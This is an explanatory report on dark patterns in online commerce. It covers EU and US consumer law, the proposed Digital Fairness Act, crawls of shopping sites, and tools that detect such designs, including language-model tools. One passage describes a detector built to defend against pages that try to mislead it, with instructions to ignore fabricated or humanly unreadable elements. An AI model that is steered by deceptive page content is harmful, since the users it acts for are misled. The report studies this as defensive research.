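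Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment "a cautious update" of the benchmark in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. In *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, Poznański partly approves of the judgment and partly criticizes it, and thinks it allows courts to construct the average consumer differently from before.

This limit matters for screening tools because models are good at naming the bias that a design plays on. After *Compass Banca*, a report that "the clock creates urgency" is at most the beginning of a legal argument, even though it sounds like a conclusion. The authority still has to show that the urgency was strong enough to change a reasonably observant person's decision.

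### The gap in the Digital Services Act

The UCPD has no provisions specific to interface design. The EU's first general ban on dark patterns is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries. The article forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions.

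The ban applies only to platforms, meaning services such as social networks and marketplaces that publish other people's content, so it does not cover a company selling supplements on its own website. Article 25(2) also excludes any practice that the UCPD or the EU's data protection law already covers. Most dark patterns that steer people toward a purchase are commercial practices under the UCPD, so they are judged by the general tests, which are based on the average consumer.

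### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), or DFA, which would close this gap. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it. The DFA would repeal the UCPD and put its contents into a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country without national versions. The Commission says that the general clause, the provisions on misleading and aggressive practices, and the existing blacklist would carry over with the same level of protection.

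*The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an article-by-article review on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that enforcement is the more important reason for the change of form, because the Commission can itself enforce only provisions that apply directly. Under Article 35(6), the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. For cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

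Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organizing or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behavior. It borrows its wording from Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface. Like the general clause, it is a standard and is no easier to automate.

The definite bans would be in a new Part III of the blacklist. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), Euronews counted ten of them in the text it saw before publication, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to or change this part through delegated acts, which it adopts itself under a power granted by the legislature. At present only the legislature can amend the blacklist, and it took 14 years to make the first additions.

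The DFA also has a new chapter of nearly twenty specific duties on topics such as influencer marketing and personalized prices. Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of these duties unfair in itself, so an authority would not need to show any effect on the average consumer. Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter, including interface design. This addresses the old complaint that sellers comply with the wording of a rule but evade its purpose, but it adds another standard.

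Subscriptions would change too. Stanciuc reports that a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted it, that sellers would have to send reminders before renewals, and that customers could cancel online in a few clicks.

BEUC, the European consumer organization, welcomed the proposal as "a much-needed tool" in its statement *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a set of reactions from researchers, think the DFA could serve consumers, competition and legal certainty together if authorities enforce it consistently. The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

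Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights group EDRi, also thinks the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The provision on addictive features fits this complaint, because services would have to let adults switch such features off but could keep offering them.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, find the name Digital Fairness Act (DFA) misleading because the law would also cover ordinary shops. They support letting the Commission update the digital part of the blacklist through delegated acts, and want that power to cover the whole list. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether this power goes too far, because EU law does not allow the legislature to delegate the essential elements of a law, and a power to create absolute bans may come close to that. It also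 considers 12 months, the proposed period between the law's entry into force and its application, a short time to redesign every consumer website in the EU. Before the text existed, critics objected that the DFA would duplicate existing rules, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported.

The reformers got less than they wanted on the average consumer. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for a new definition reflecting the fact that anyone can be vulnerable online. The Commission kept the general clause and changed the test for vulnerable groups. Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgment. Recent bereavement could then count, which is fairer to consumers, but any tool would find this kind of vulnerability harder to detect from a web page.

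### The supplement offer under EU law

If the countdown reaches zero and the same offer continues, the seller has falsely stated a time limit, and entry 7 very probably bans the practice. The entry also requires that the seller meant to hurry the buyer, but a ten-minute clock on a sales page has few other purposes. If entry 7 applies, the official does not need to consider how an average consumer reacts to the clock.

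To a shopper, a false "Only 3 left" is similar to a false deadline, but the law treats them differently. Entry 7 covers claims about limited time, not limited quantity. Entry 18 covers materially inaccurate information about the chances of finding a product, but only if the trader intends to make people buy on worse terms than the market normally offers. Otherwise a false stock claim falls under Article 6, which also requires the official to find that the claim was likely to change the average consumer's decision. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the DFA would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, which would remove that step.

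Entry 20 would ban the phrase "free 14-day trial" if the seller charged a $4.95 "processing fee" to start the trial, but the invented page has no such fee. The seller would argue that the trial is free because a customer who cancels in time pays nothing. An official would answer that the customer is signing up for a subscription at $59.95 a month. Entry 20 does not specify which description is right.

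The small grey type falls under Article 7. The price is listed as material information, so the official only has to decide whether the seller gave it so unclearly that the average consumer would miss it, and whether that consumer would otherwise have declined the trial. Under the DFA, the question would be whether the customer actively accepted the paid plan, which a record of the sign-up could show.

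Entry 29 of the blacklist, which bans demanding payment for products that the consumer did not ask for, might also apply after the first charge. In 2018 the Court of Justice applied it to Italian phone companies that had sold SIM cards with paid services already switched on. It held that customers had not asked for the services if the companies had not properly told them about the services and their cost, and it doubted that the average buyer of a SIM card would have known. On that reasoning, the monthly supplement might be unrequested if the grey type was too hard to see, so an official applying this entry would still have to ask what the average consumer noticed.

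The crossed-out $120 breaks the 30-day rule on prior prices. For "clinically shown to improve sleep", a 2006 food law is more useful than the UCPD, because it prohibits health claims about foods and supplements unless the EU has authorized them. An official can check whether the claim is authorized before reading any studies. Entry 17, which bans false claims that a product cures illness, would matter if the page promised to cure insomnia.

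### Rules and standards on both sides of the Atlantic

| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| False time limit | Standard | Rule (entry 7) |
| False low-stock claim | Standard | Mostly a standard; a rule under the DFA |
| Former price in a sale | Standard | Rule (lowest price in at least 30 days) |
| Free trial that becomes a subscription | Rule on when to disclose the terms, standard on how clearly | Standard; active acceptance under the DFA |
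| Cancellation | Standard ("simple") | Standard (no "onerous" barriers) |
| Anything else | Deception and unfairness | Misleading and aggressive practices, general clause |

The definite American duties on this page concern the steps of a subscription sale, while the European ones mostly concern what the seller says. A tool for US law therefore gains more from going through a checkout than a tool for EU law, which can do more with the page's text and a price history. The DFA would bring EU law closer to the American approach on subscriptions and take it much further than US law on interface design.

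### Whether longer blacklists make automation easier

If a practice is on the blacklist, a machine does not have to judge its effect on the average consumer, which is the hardest question for it. The blacklist helps most when the remaining facts are visible. A program can open a checkout and see whether an add-on box is already ticked. Whether pop-ups amount to nagging is less clear, but a program can at least count them. The DFA's rule for influencers would require each post to use the exact words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration".

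A program can easily search a post for two phrases, but the influencer rule applies only if somebody paid for the post, and an unlabeled post does not reveal that. Many entries on the list of banned practices depend on a hidden fact like this, most often because they include the word "falsely". A program can test a countdown by waiting for it to reach zero, but without stock records it will flag honest and dishonest stock labels alike.

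Other entries depend on what the trader intended or knew. Bait and switch, entry 6, requires an intention to promote a different product. The DFA's ban on harmful personalized pricing would apply only if the trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that the buyer was a minor or vulnerable. Some entries also contain an open-ended standard. For example, a shop may not say that its reviews come from real buyers unless it has taken "reasonable and proportionate steps" to check.

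Article 12 of the UCPD lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. An agency could therefore use a program to collect every "only 3 left" label in a market, then demand stock records from the sellers it cares about most. The program would only have to recognize the claim, not determine whether it is false. A shopper's agent can't demand those records, so it can only decide how far to believe the label.

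## Catalogs and crawls of dark patterns

A program can detect a countdown clock, a pre-ticked box or the words "only 3 left" on a web page, but it cannot tell from the page how these designs affect consumers. Researchers have described such designs in catalogs of dark patterns and used the catalogs to search thousands of sites.

### From Brignull's list to a shared vocabulary

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. He collected and named examples from shopping and travel sites, mainly to warn the public. A "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to leave. "Confirmshaming" means wording the refusal so that people feel ashamed to choose it, as in "No thanks, I hate saving money".

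In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues grouped examples of dark patterns into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Nagging repeats the same request, and obstruction makes a task harder than necessary. Sneaking hides or delays information that users would probably object to. Interface interference makes some choices more prominent than others, and forced action makes people do something extra, such as open an account, before they can finish their task.

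Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, borrowed many of these names but started from what they found on shopping sites, which they grouped into 15 types and seven categories. They also asked whether each type weights the choices unequally, conceals its influence, creates false beliefs, hides information or restricts what users can choose. The question about false beliefs is closest to the legal definition of deception, and they found that countdown clocks sometimes create such beliefs.

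Governments wanted a shared definition of dark patterns, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, offered one in *Dark Commercial Patterns* (2022). It covers online designs that subvert or impair consumers' autonomy, decisions or choices. The report adds that the harm from these designs is often hard to measure.

By then the lists overlapped and used different names for the same patterns. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counted 69 types in eight academic catalogs. To organize them, Gray, Santos, Bielova and Mildner published an ontology in 2024, a vocabulary that also defines how its terms relate to each other. They reduced more than 200 patterns to 64 types on three levels, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025). The high and middle levels describe strategies that could appear in any technology, and the low level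 describes what a user encounters in a particular setting.

The clock on the supplement page has a label at each level. At the high level it is "social engineering", which covers patterns that exploit people's biases and social habits. At the middle level it is "urgency", which also covers a line saying that a sale ends soon. At the low level it is a "countdown timer". A program can find the timer by searching for digits that change every second, but it has to infer the urgency.

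None of the three levels establishes whether the clock is false, which is the main thing a lawyer would ask. The FTC staff's 2022 report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* includes falsity in its examples. As the legal blog ILN IP Insider summarizes it, the report lists timers "on offers that are not actually time-limited" and claims that an item is almost sold out when there is plenty. This list is closer to the law than the academic catalogs but harder to search for.

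### From pattern to law

The table matches eight common patterns with the provisions most likely to apply. The Consumer Rights Directive, an EU law, requires sellers to disclose certain facts and get separate consent to extra charges.

| Pattern | United States | European Union | What a page may not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | Deception, if the deadline is false | Blacklist entry 7, if the deadline is false | Whether the offer ends at zero |
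| Low-stock or "just bought" message | Deception, if false | UCPD Article 6, if false; entry 18 in some cases | Stock and order records |
| Item added to the basket unasked | Unfairness, if the buyer never agreed to pay | Consumer Rights Directive | Whether buyers notice it |
| Fees revealed at the last step | Fee rule for event tickets and short-term lodging; otherwise deception | UCPD Article 7; Consumer Rights Directive | The fees, until the last step |
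| Hidden subscription | ROSCA; deception | UCPD Article 7; Consumer Rights Directive | Whether buyers understood the terms |
| Hard to cancel | ROSCA ("simple" way to stop charges) | UCPD Article 9 ("onerous" barriers) | The steps after sign-up |
| Confirmshaming | Usually nothing on its own | General clause, if it distorts the average consumer's decision | Its effect on choices |
| Advertisement dressed as news | Deception through the format | Blacklist entry 11 | Who paid for it |

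Some of these designs are often lawful. A clock that counts down to the real end of a sale, for example, gives shoppers useful information. Mathur and colleagues concede that even experts disagree about some designs, such as clocks showing how long a shopper has left to qualify for free shipping.

Confirmshaming is annoying, but anyone who reads "No thanks, I hate saving money" can see what the seller is doing, and the sentence gives no false information about the offer. The researchers therefore classify it as neither covert nor deceptive. Amazon's settlement required it to replace a similar button, but no court decided whether the wording was unlawful.

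The catalogs also leave out a great deal of deception. A false claim that a product is "clinically shown to improve sleep" involves no interface trick, so a tool built from a catalog would miss it. None of the 15 types in the shopping study is specifically for fake former prices, although "visual interference" includes some inflated discounts.

Some laws use the term "dark pattern" more narrowly than researchers do, which adds to the confusion. The definition in the Digital Services Act closely follows the wording of the act's ban, which suggests that every dark pattern on a platform is illegal by definition. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, rejects that usage and asks separately when a dark pattern deserves a legal response. Brenncke also limits the term to designs that exploit behavioral biases, excluding coercion, which takes options away. Under that definition, a shop that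 refuses to show its products to anyone without an account might not be using a dark pattern, though Mathur and colleagues count this practice as one.

Brenncke thinks a design can violate a consumer's autonomy in six ways, only one of which is deception. The others include adding friction and getting people to agree without reflection. Asking a tool for "dark patterns" should therefore produce a different list than asking it for "deception".

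### How far the designs change choices

A catalog entry describes a design, but whether the design is legal usually depends on its effect on people. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured such effects experimentally in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They told a representative sample of American consumers that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied what people had to do to decline it.

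The control group got a plain choice. In the mild version, a prominent button recommended accepting, and people who refused had to pick a statement that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added screens that people had to sit through and a confusingly worded question. The share who stayed enrolled was 11.3% in the control group, 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group.

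The enrollment rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the mild group than in the control group, so the mild designs changed the outcome for about one person in seven. More than half of those who stayed enrolled in the mild group would have declined if the choice had been plain. One in seven could well be "a significant minority" in the FTC's sense. But the experiment counted who stayed enrolled, and people can give up on a tedious form without believing anything false. The result is better evidence of a changed transactional decision, which is part of the EU test, though a court would still have to decide whether an average consumer would have given in.

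Only the aggressive designs made people angry, so a company can use mild designs to gain customers with little harm to its reputation. Less educated people were also significantly more susceptible to the mild designs than well-educated people, which is a problem for a legal test based on a reasonably well-informed and observant buyer.

Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual designs in another experiment. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and appeals to what other people do had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act now did not make them more likely to buy. Urgency may work better in a shop, where people have already chosen something they want. But an official who cannot rely on entry 7 of the EU blacklist should not assume that a countdown changes decisions just because a catalog lists it.

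Luguri and Strahilevitz propose a numerical threshold for unlawful designs, based on the kind of A/B test companies use to compare two versions of a page. This would turn part of the legal standard into a rule. It would fit awkwardly with the EU's average consumer test, which is not statistical, and an outsider who sees only the winning version would not have the numbers needed to apply it.

### The crawl of 11,000 shopping sites

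To measure how common dark patterns are in online shops, Mathur and colleagues built a crawler, a program that browses shops as a customer would. They started with 361,102 popular websites and used a commercial service to pick out those that sell products, which left 46,569. They then used another program to remove the sites that were not in English, which left 19,455.

To find products, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a web address whether it led to a product page. The crawler followed the most promising links until it found an "Add to cart" button. It collected at most five products per shop and stopped searching a shop after 100 pages or 15 minutes. It gathered 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.

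On each product page, the crawler tried to choose options such as size and color, put the product in the cart, and go on to the checkout without paying. In a sample of 100 pages that the researchers checked, it reached the checkout on 66 and only added the product to the cart on another 14. It failed on complicated products, such as a rug with dimensions to fill in.

The crawler saved screenshots and the code of each page, and cut the visible text into segments, such as a button label or a line under the price. It also recorded text that appeared later, to catch pop-ups and countdown timers. This produced about 13 million segments. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 5 left" became the same segment, and then removed duplicates, which left about 1.3 million.

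The 1.3 million text segments were too many to read unsorted, so the researchers used a program to group them. It represented each segment by the words it contained, compressed those word counts into three numbers, and put segments with similar numbers into the same cluster. This produced 10,277 clusters for a person to look through, since the program did not decide which of them were dark patterns.

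One researcher went through all the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain something of interest. Two researchers then examined 200 of these independently, looking at screenshots and visiting the sites. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.74. After they discussed their differences, one of them examined the rest alone.

The result was 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or about 11.1% of those crawled. Popular shops were more likely to have them. The counts for each type were very uneven:

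| Type | Instances |
|---|---|
| Low-stock message | 632 |
| Countdown timer | 393 |
| Activity message ("35 people added this item to cart") | 313 |
| Confirmshaming | 169 |
| Limited-time message without a date | 88 |
| Pressured selling | 67 |
| High-demand message | 47 |
| Hard to cancel | 31 |
| Visual interference | 25 |
| Hidden subscription | 14 |
| Testimonials of uncertain origin | 12 |
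| Trick questions | 9 |
| Item added to the basket unasked | 7 |
| Forced enrollment | 6 |
| Hidden costs | 5 |

The method explains part of this pattern. Stock messages and clocks are short, repetitive text, which is easy to cluster. The clustering ignored appearance, so it could not pick out a faint grey line or an oversized button. The researchers found the 25 cases of visual interference only because they were looking at those pages for other reasons. The crawler never bought anything, so it could not observe what happens after a sale or try to cancel a subscription. The researchers found the 31 hard-to-cancel cases from what the shops wrote, such as terms requiring a phone call.

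The counts also depend on definitions. Mathur and colleagues counted a marketing opt-out as a trick question only if it first announced the unwanted practice, as in "We want to send you marketing email", and then explained which box to tick. Gray and colleagues would also count a plain "Please tick here to opt-out". The crawl found 23 opt-outs without such an opening, so the broader definition would have raised the number of trick questions from 9 to 32.

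### Telling a false clock from a true one

A countdown timer looks the same whether or not its deadline is real, so the researchers' crawler revisited pages with changing elements every four hours for five days. The researchers joined the screenshots of each timer into a video to see what happened when it reached zero. They called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer was still available after it ran out.

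Of the 393 timers, 157 (40%) were deceptive, and these appeared on 140 shops. At the clothing shop JustFab, a discount was still valid after its 60-minute clock had run out. The other 236 timers may not all have been genuine, since five days is too short to see a week-long clock run out. Deciding whether an offer is the same one also takes some judgment. Most of the discounted products in Mattress Firm's "flash sale" stayed the same from day to day, but a seller in that position could argue that each clock belonged to a new sale.

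Stock messages are harder to check, because an honest shop's numbers also fall. The researchers excluded shops whose numbers never changed and read the code of the others to see where the numbers came from. On 17 shops, the numbers were unrelated to actual stock. The code lowered the number on a fixed schedule on 16 of them and picked a random number whenever the page loaded on the other. Eight of the 17 used ready-made software from other companies.

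The test that found 17 false stock messages out of 632 catches little. It cannot catch a shop that shows the same invented "only 3 left" for weeks, because the researchers assumed that unchanging numbers were unlikely to be deceptive. Some true messages may mislead too. The shoe shop 6pm showed "Only X left" for nearly all its products. When a product was sold out, it told visitors that they had "just missed it", even if the product had been out of stock for days.

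By reading code, the researchers also found 29 deceptive activity messages on 20 shops. In most of them, a random number generator produced the count of people "currently viewing" a product. The secondhand clothing site ThredUp displayed recent purchases by people with made-up names and locations. The researchers left out messages that came from a shop's own server because they could not see how those were made, so a shop could hide an invented number from this test by generating it on its server.

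The researchers classed 234 instances on 183 shops as deceptive, and these checks account for 203 of them. The researchers call such practices "unambiguously unlawful" in the United States and the EU. An official could use this kind of evidence without first asking the seller for records. Code that lowers the displayed stock count on a schedule also helps show that the effect was intentional.

Many shops don't write the code themselves. The researchers identified 22 companies whose tools display activity messages, and found the tools on 1,066 of the shops. Two of the companies advertised that their tools could fake activity. One wrote that its plugin "will create fake orders of the selected products". The e-commerce company Shopify temporarily removed another popular tool because it let shops enter invented sales. A screening program could recognize these tools by their web addresses, but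 their presence is weak evidence of deception, because most can also display real orders.

Comparing sites can also reveal false claims. The researchers searched the web for the text of customer testimonials and found the same ones on the sites of two sports jersey shops under different customers' names, so at least one shop was lying about who wrote them.

### Sweeps by authorities

Consumer agencies also count dark patterns, in coordinated checks called sweeps. Officials in several countries examine the same kind of website during the same period, using a common list of questions. In January 2023, the European Commission announced that national authorities had found manipulative practices on 148 of 399 online shops, or 37%. Brenncke cites this figure as evidence of how widespread such practices are. The officials checked for three practices and found false countdown timers on 42 shops,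 designs that steered people toward particular choices on 54, and hidden information on 70.

A year later, the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network ran a sweep of 642 websites and apps that sell subscriptions. Twenty-seven consumer authorities from 26 countries took part. They found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps, and more than one on nearly 67%. The most common were sneaking and interface interference, the kinds the text-based crawl was least able to detect.

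The figures of 11%, 37% and 76% do not show a trend from 2019 to 2024, because the three studies covered different shops and used different methods. Mathur and colleagues ran a program over text on thousands of popular shops. The EU officials examined far fewer shops for three practices, one of which was false by definition. The 2024 sweep covered only subscription sellers, who have more opportunity to hide a renewal date or obstruct a cancellation, and it relied on people, who can see a faint grey line.

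None of these figures measures how many businesses break the law. A site counts if any page examined has even one listed design, including an accurate countdown clock or a decline button with silly wording. The 2019 crawl found dark patterns at 1,254 shops, but the researchers classed the practices of only 183 of them as deceptive, or 1.6% of all the shops crawled. The 2024 sweep did not determine whether any of the practices it found were unlawful.

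Prevalence figures can also underestimate lawbreaking. The 2019 crawl did not examine claims about the products, so it would not have counted a shop that sold worthless pills on a page without dark patterns. Even the 1.6% figure omits fake countdown timers that ran for more than five days and every invented number that came from a server. Estimating a violation rate would require drawing a random sample of offers, investigating the facts behind each one and applying a particular country's law, which is far more work than a crawl.

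### Advertisements dressed as news

An advertorial is an advertisement written and laid out like a news article. A program can look for this deceptive format, but it usually cannot check the claims about the product. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) searched for advertorials on websites that also showed signs of fraud or other abuse. They did not study paid articles published by news outlets themselves.

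Between October 2024 and February 2025, a crawler visited 450 news websites from around the world five times each, from two places in the EU and one in the United States. It collected 186,124 different advertising links and followed them. The researchers flagged a destination page only if it met two conditions. It had to have typical features of advertorials, such as a fake Facebook comment section or one of 103 disclaimer phrases in seven languages. A classifier trained on ratings from security services such as VirusTotal also had to label its website as suspicious.

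The researchers tested the combined method on 731 pages that people had labeled by hand. It flagged no ordinary advertisements, so its precision was 100%, but it found only about 60% of the 229 advertorials. The researchers chose this balance because they wanted a reliable minimum. The high precision may come partly from how people labeled the pages. In interviews after an earlier round of labeling, the two reviewers said they had relied mainly on disclaimers and recurring page layouts, much the same clues the program uses. A well-made fake article with no disclaimer and no comment section might get past both the reviewers and the program.

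Depending on where the crawler connected from, 35% to 37% of the news sites carried at least one advertisement leading to a flagged page. The crawler found 223 different advertorial websites when it connected from the United States, compared with 93 and 88 from the two European locations. About 44% of the advertorial websites promoted health products, compared with 6% of ordinary advertisements. Deceptive designs may therefore often appear on the same page as false health claims, which no catalog lists, although the researchers did not test whether the products worked.

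Papadogiannakis and colleagues also measured how the pages disclosed that they were advertisements. Many had a short banner at the top, such as "Advertorial". The full disclaimer typically came 96% of the way down the page. About 42% of disclaimers had less contrast with the background than the usual accessibility minimum, and 69% of disclaimers and banners were in type smaller than the page's median. The disclaimers were written at roughly an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, compared with a fifth- or sixth-grade level for the articles.

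Researchers can check some of the deception on these pages by comparing sites, as with the jersey shops. The same username appeared in the comments on seven weight-loss sites, and the whole discussion was identical, down to the times of the posts. One "author" had published under the same name and photograph on at least 11 websites. The researchers found no sign that the authors they checked were real people, and they found the authors' photographs on unrelated sites.

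The researchers conclude that the pages fail both the FTC's guidelines and the UCPD. That is hard to dispute for the fake comments, but less certain for the format. Entry 11 of the EU blacklist bans paid editorial content in the media if the seller does not make the payment clear. An official would have to decide whether a page on the seller's own website is "in the media", and whether the word "Advertorial" at the top is clear enough. The US test would be the net impression, which includes how the news site labeled the link to the page. The study did not examine those labels.

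## Detecting dark patterns with language models

Mathur and colleagues needed a person to look through 10,277 clusters of text before they could count any dark patterns on shopping sites. Later researchers tried to automate that step too, with programs that identify the patterns on a page. The first of these programs applied hand-written rules to a single screenshot. Language models have since replaced many of the rules, and some recent systems click through a site as a visitor would.

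### Detectors that read one screenshot

*AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) detects dark patterns from a list of visual and verbal clues. It takes a screenshot of an app or web page and returns the names and positions of any of ten patterns it finds. An image model is trained to find six kinds of icon that often accompany dark patterns, such as the star in a request for a rating. The tool also searches the on-screen text for telltale phrases, compares the colors and positions of neighboring elements, and combines the clues. On a test set with 301 labeled instances, its precision was 0.66, its recall 0.67 and its F1 0.65. F1 reached 0.82 for five of the ten patterns, so the others were much harder to detect.

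*Unveiling the Tricks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents UIGuard, a similar tool for phone apps. It extracts the text, icons, colors and checkboxes from a screenshot and compares them with handwritten patterns. The words "remove ads", for example, suggest an offer to pay to avoid advertising. A bright "Install" button beside a pale "No Thanks" suggests "false hierarchy", in which one option stands out more than an equally available one. UIGuard can name and locate 14 types of dark pattern. Its F1 score on 1,660 labeled instances was 0.79, and it correctly identified whether a screen contained any dark pattern 93% of the time.

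Those scores are weak evidence of how UIGuard would handle the supplement page, because its test set contained no countdown offers and only one free trial that turned into a subscription. Of the 1,660 instances, 684 were close buttons that were too small.

Chen and colleagues also tested how people respond to the tool's mistakes. They showed 58 participants its results, including five wrong flags. Participants gave 92 explanations of why they had not spotted these supposed patterns themselves. In 76 (83%), they accepted the flag and blamed themselves. The participants were app users, and trained officials might be more skeptical, but the result suggests that agencies may not be able to rely on human reviewers to catch a tool's false alarms.

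Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, replaced the handwritten rules with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. In their tool, DPGuard, a small image classifier first decides whether a screenshot contains any dark pattern, and GPT-4o then sorts the flagged screenshots into 21 types. Using the classifier first saves money and was also more accurate. It recognized 88% of screens with a dark pattern and 87% of those without, compared with 80% and 75% for GPT-4o. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite its own instructions over 25 rounds, keeping the versions that worked best on samples of screenshots, but this raised its F1 for naming the type of pattern only from 0.50 to 0.53.

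DPGuard's overall F1 was 0.73 on mobile apps and 0.50 on websites when every instance counted equally. When every type counted equally, so that rare patterns mattered as much as common ones, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.34. The gap between apps and websites comes partly from the scoring, which treats "no dark pattern" as a type. Screens without dark patterns made up 42% of the mobile items but only 12% of the website items, and DPGuard recognized the mobile ones almost perfectly.

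The website scores were low for the patterns on the supplement page. F1 was 0.34 for subscriptions that renew after a trial, 0.25 for costs the seller does not show at the start, and 0.45 for information in small grey type or behind a link. F1 was 0.59 for the category "toying with emotion", which combines countdown timers, low-stock messages and confirmshaming. A lawyer would want to separate these three, since confirmshaming is usually legal and a false deadline is not.

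Shi and colleagues also ran the older tools on their collection of screenshots. UIGuard's F1 on mobile apps was 0.67, and AidUI's was 0.59 on apps and 0.32 on websites. The collection includes types of dark patterns that the older tools do not cover, which may explain part of the difference from the tools' original scores.

The researchers then ran DPGuard on popular apps and websites, and it detected at least one dark pattern on 25.7% of the apps and 49.0% of the websites they could examine. The most common types on websites were false hierarchy, hidden information and forced enrollment, for which the tool's F1 was between 0.34 and 0.45. The 49.0% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of websites with suspicious designs, and a worse estimate of the share with illegal practices.

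The system in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (2024) converts a screenshot into a text list of the elements on the page and their features, and a language model then uses the list to label the elements. The system works from screenshots because a page's underlying code can change from one visit to the next while the page looks much the same.

In *DeceptiLens*, Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o the narrower question of whether one named pattern was present in one screenshot, and gave it a relevant passage from the academic literature. The model answered yes or no and explained which features it had relied on. Fourteen researchers who had published on dark patterns answered the same questions, with three judging each screenshot.

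All three experts agreed on 72% of the screenshots. On these, the model's answer matched theirs 88.7% of the time, and it found every pattern that all three experts had found. Where the experts split two to one, the model agreed with the majority only 57.1% of the time, not much better than chance. The average of these two figures, weighted by the number of screenshots, is about 80%, but the paper reports an overall accuracy of 90.5%.

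A benchmark of clear examples would therefore make such a tool look better than it is. Some of the model's apparent errors on the disputed screenshots may not be errors, since a third of the experts agreed with it.

The experts mostly found the model's explanations clear and correct. But in one case it described a checkbox as ticked when it was not, and it sometimes assumed that a seller's claim was false. Some experts also thought the tool would not help regulators, because it used academic vocabulary and gave no legal arguments.

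### Patterns that unfold over several steps

Many of the disagreements among the experts came from the screenshots. One expert, discussing claims such as countdowns, objected that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful". Others wanted to see the steps before and after the one shown.

Chen and colleagues call a pattern static if one screen is enough to identify it and dynamic if it depends on earlier screens, on how the user got there or on what the user wanted. To find a hidden cost, a tool has to compare the final price with the price on earlier screens. To conclude that an app offers no way to cancel, it has to look through the whole app. A ticked box falls in between, because either the company or the user could have ticked it.

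UIGuard was designed only for static patterns and those between static and dynamic. Mansur and colleagues similarly chose ten of the 27 types in their catalog because these have clear clues on a single screen. They left other patterns, such as adding an item to the basket without the shopper's consent, for later work.

A better model alone cannot fix this problem. Current models read screenshots better than GPT-4o did, but they cannot describe a page they have not been shown. A screenshot of the supplement page is enough to find the grey line, but it does not show the order of the checkout steps, which matters under ROSCA.

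In one test from *ScamWorld* (2026), a collection of imitation fraud sites for testing agents, an agent had to buy an online course advertised for a single payment. The agent read the fine print, opened the terms mentioned there, found a membership costing $29 a month, and stopped before paying. A tool that saw only the course page could have noticed the fine print but not the price of the membership.

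Researchers have therefore added exploration to their detectors. *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024) observes that earlier automated tools for phone apps handled only static patterns and still needed a person to explore the app. The system in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) has one component that explores a website and another that looks for deceptive patterns affecting privacy. Its designers compared the explorer with a program that opens every linked page, which is thorough but slow. Because pages might mislead the detector, its instructions warn that some screenshots may be fabricated and tell it to ignore elements that a human could not understand.

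A model that explores a site may still fail to recognize the dark patterns it encounters. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested whether language models could identify dark patterns from the screenshots and text of each step in a web task. Every model correctly identified a pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks that contained one. Accuracy at individual steps ranged from 32% to 71% across models. Spotting the pattern once may be enough to warn a shopper, but an investigator who has to document a whole checkout needs more consistent results.

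Two other sources show that detection performance depends heavily on the test. A detector in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) reached an F1 of 0.895, but its developers trained and tested it on different parts of the same collection. It still missed patterns that appeared several clicks into a site and raised false alarms over pushy but legitimate pop-ups. *Don't Click That* (2026) introduces a more varied test set, with 200 deceptive samples from real commercial websites and 297 that a program made by inserting patterns into realistic layouts.

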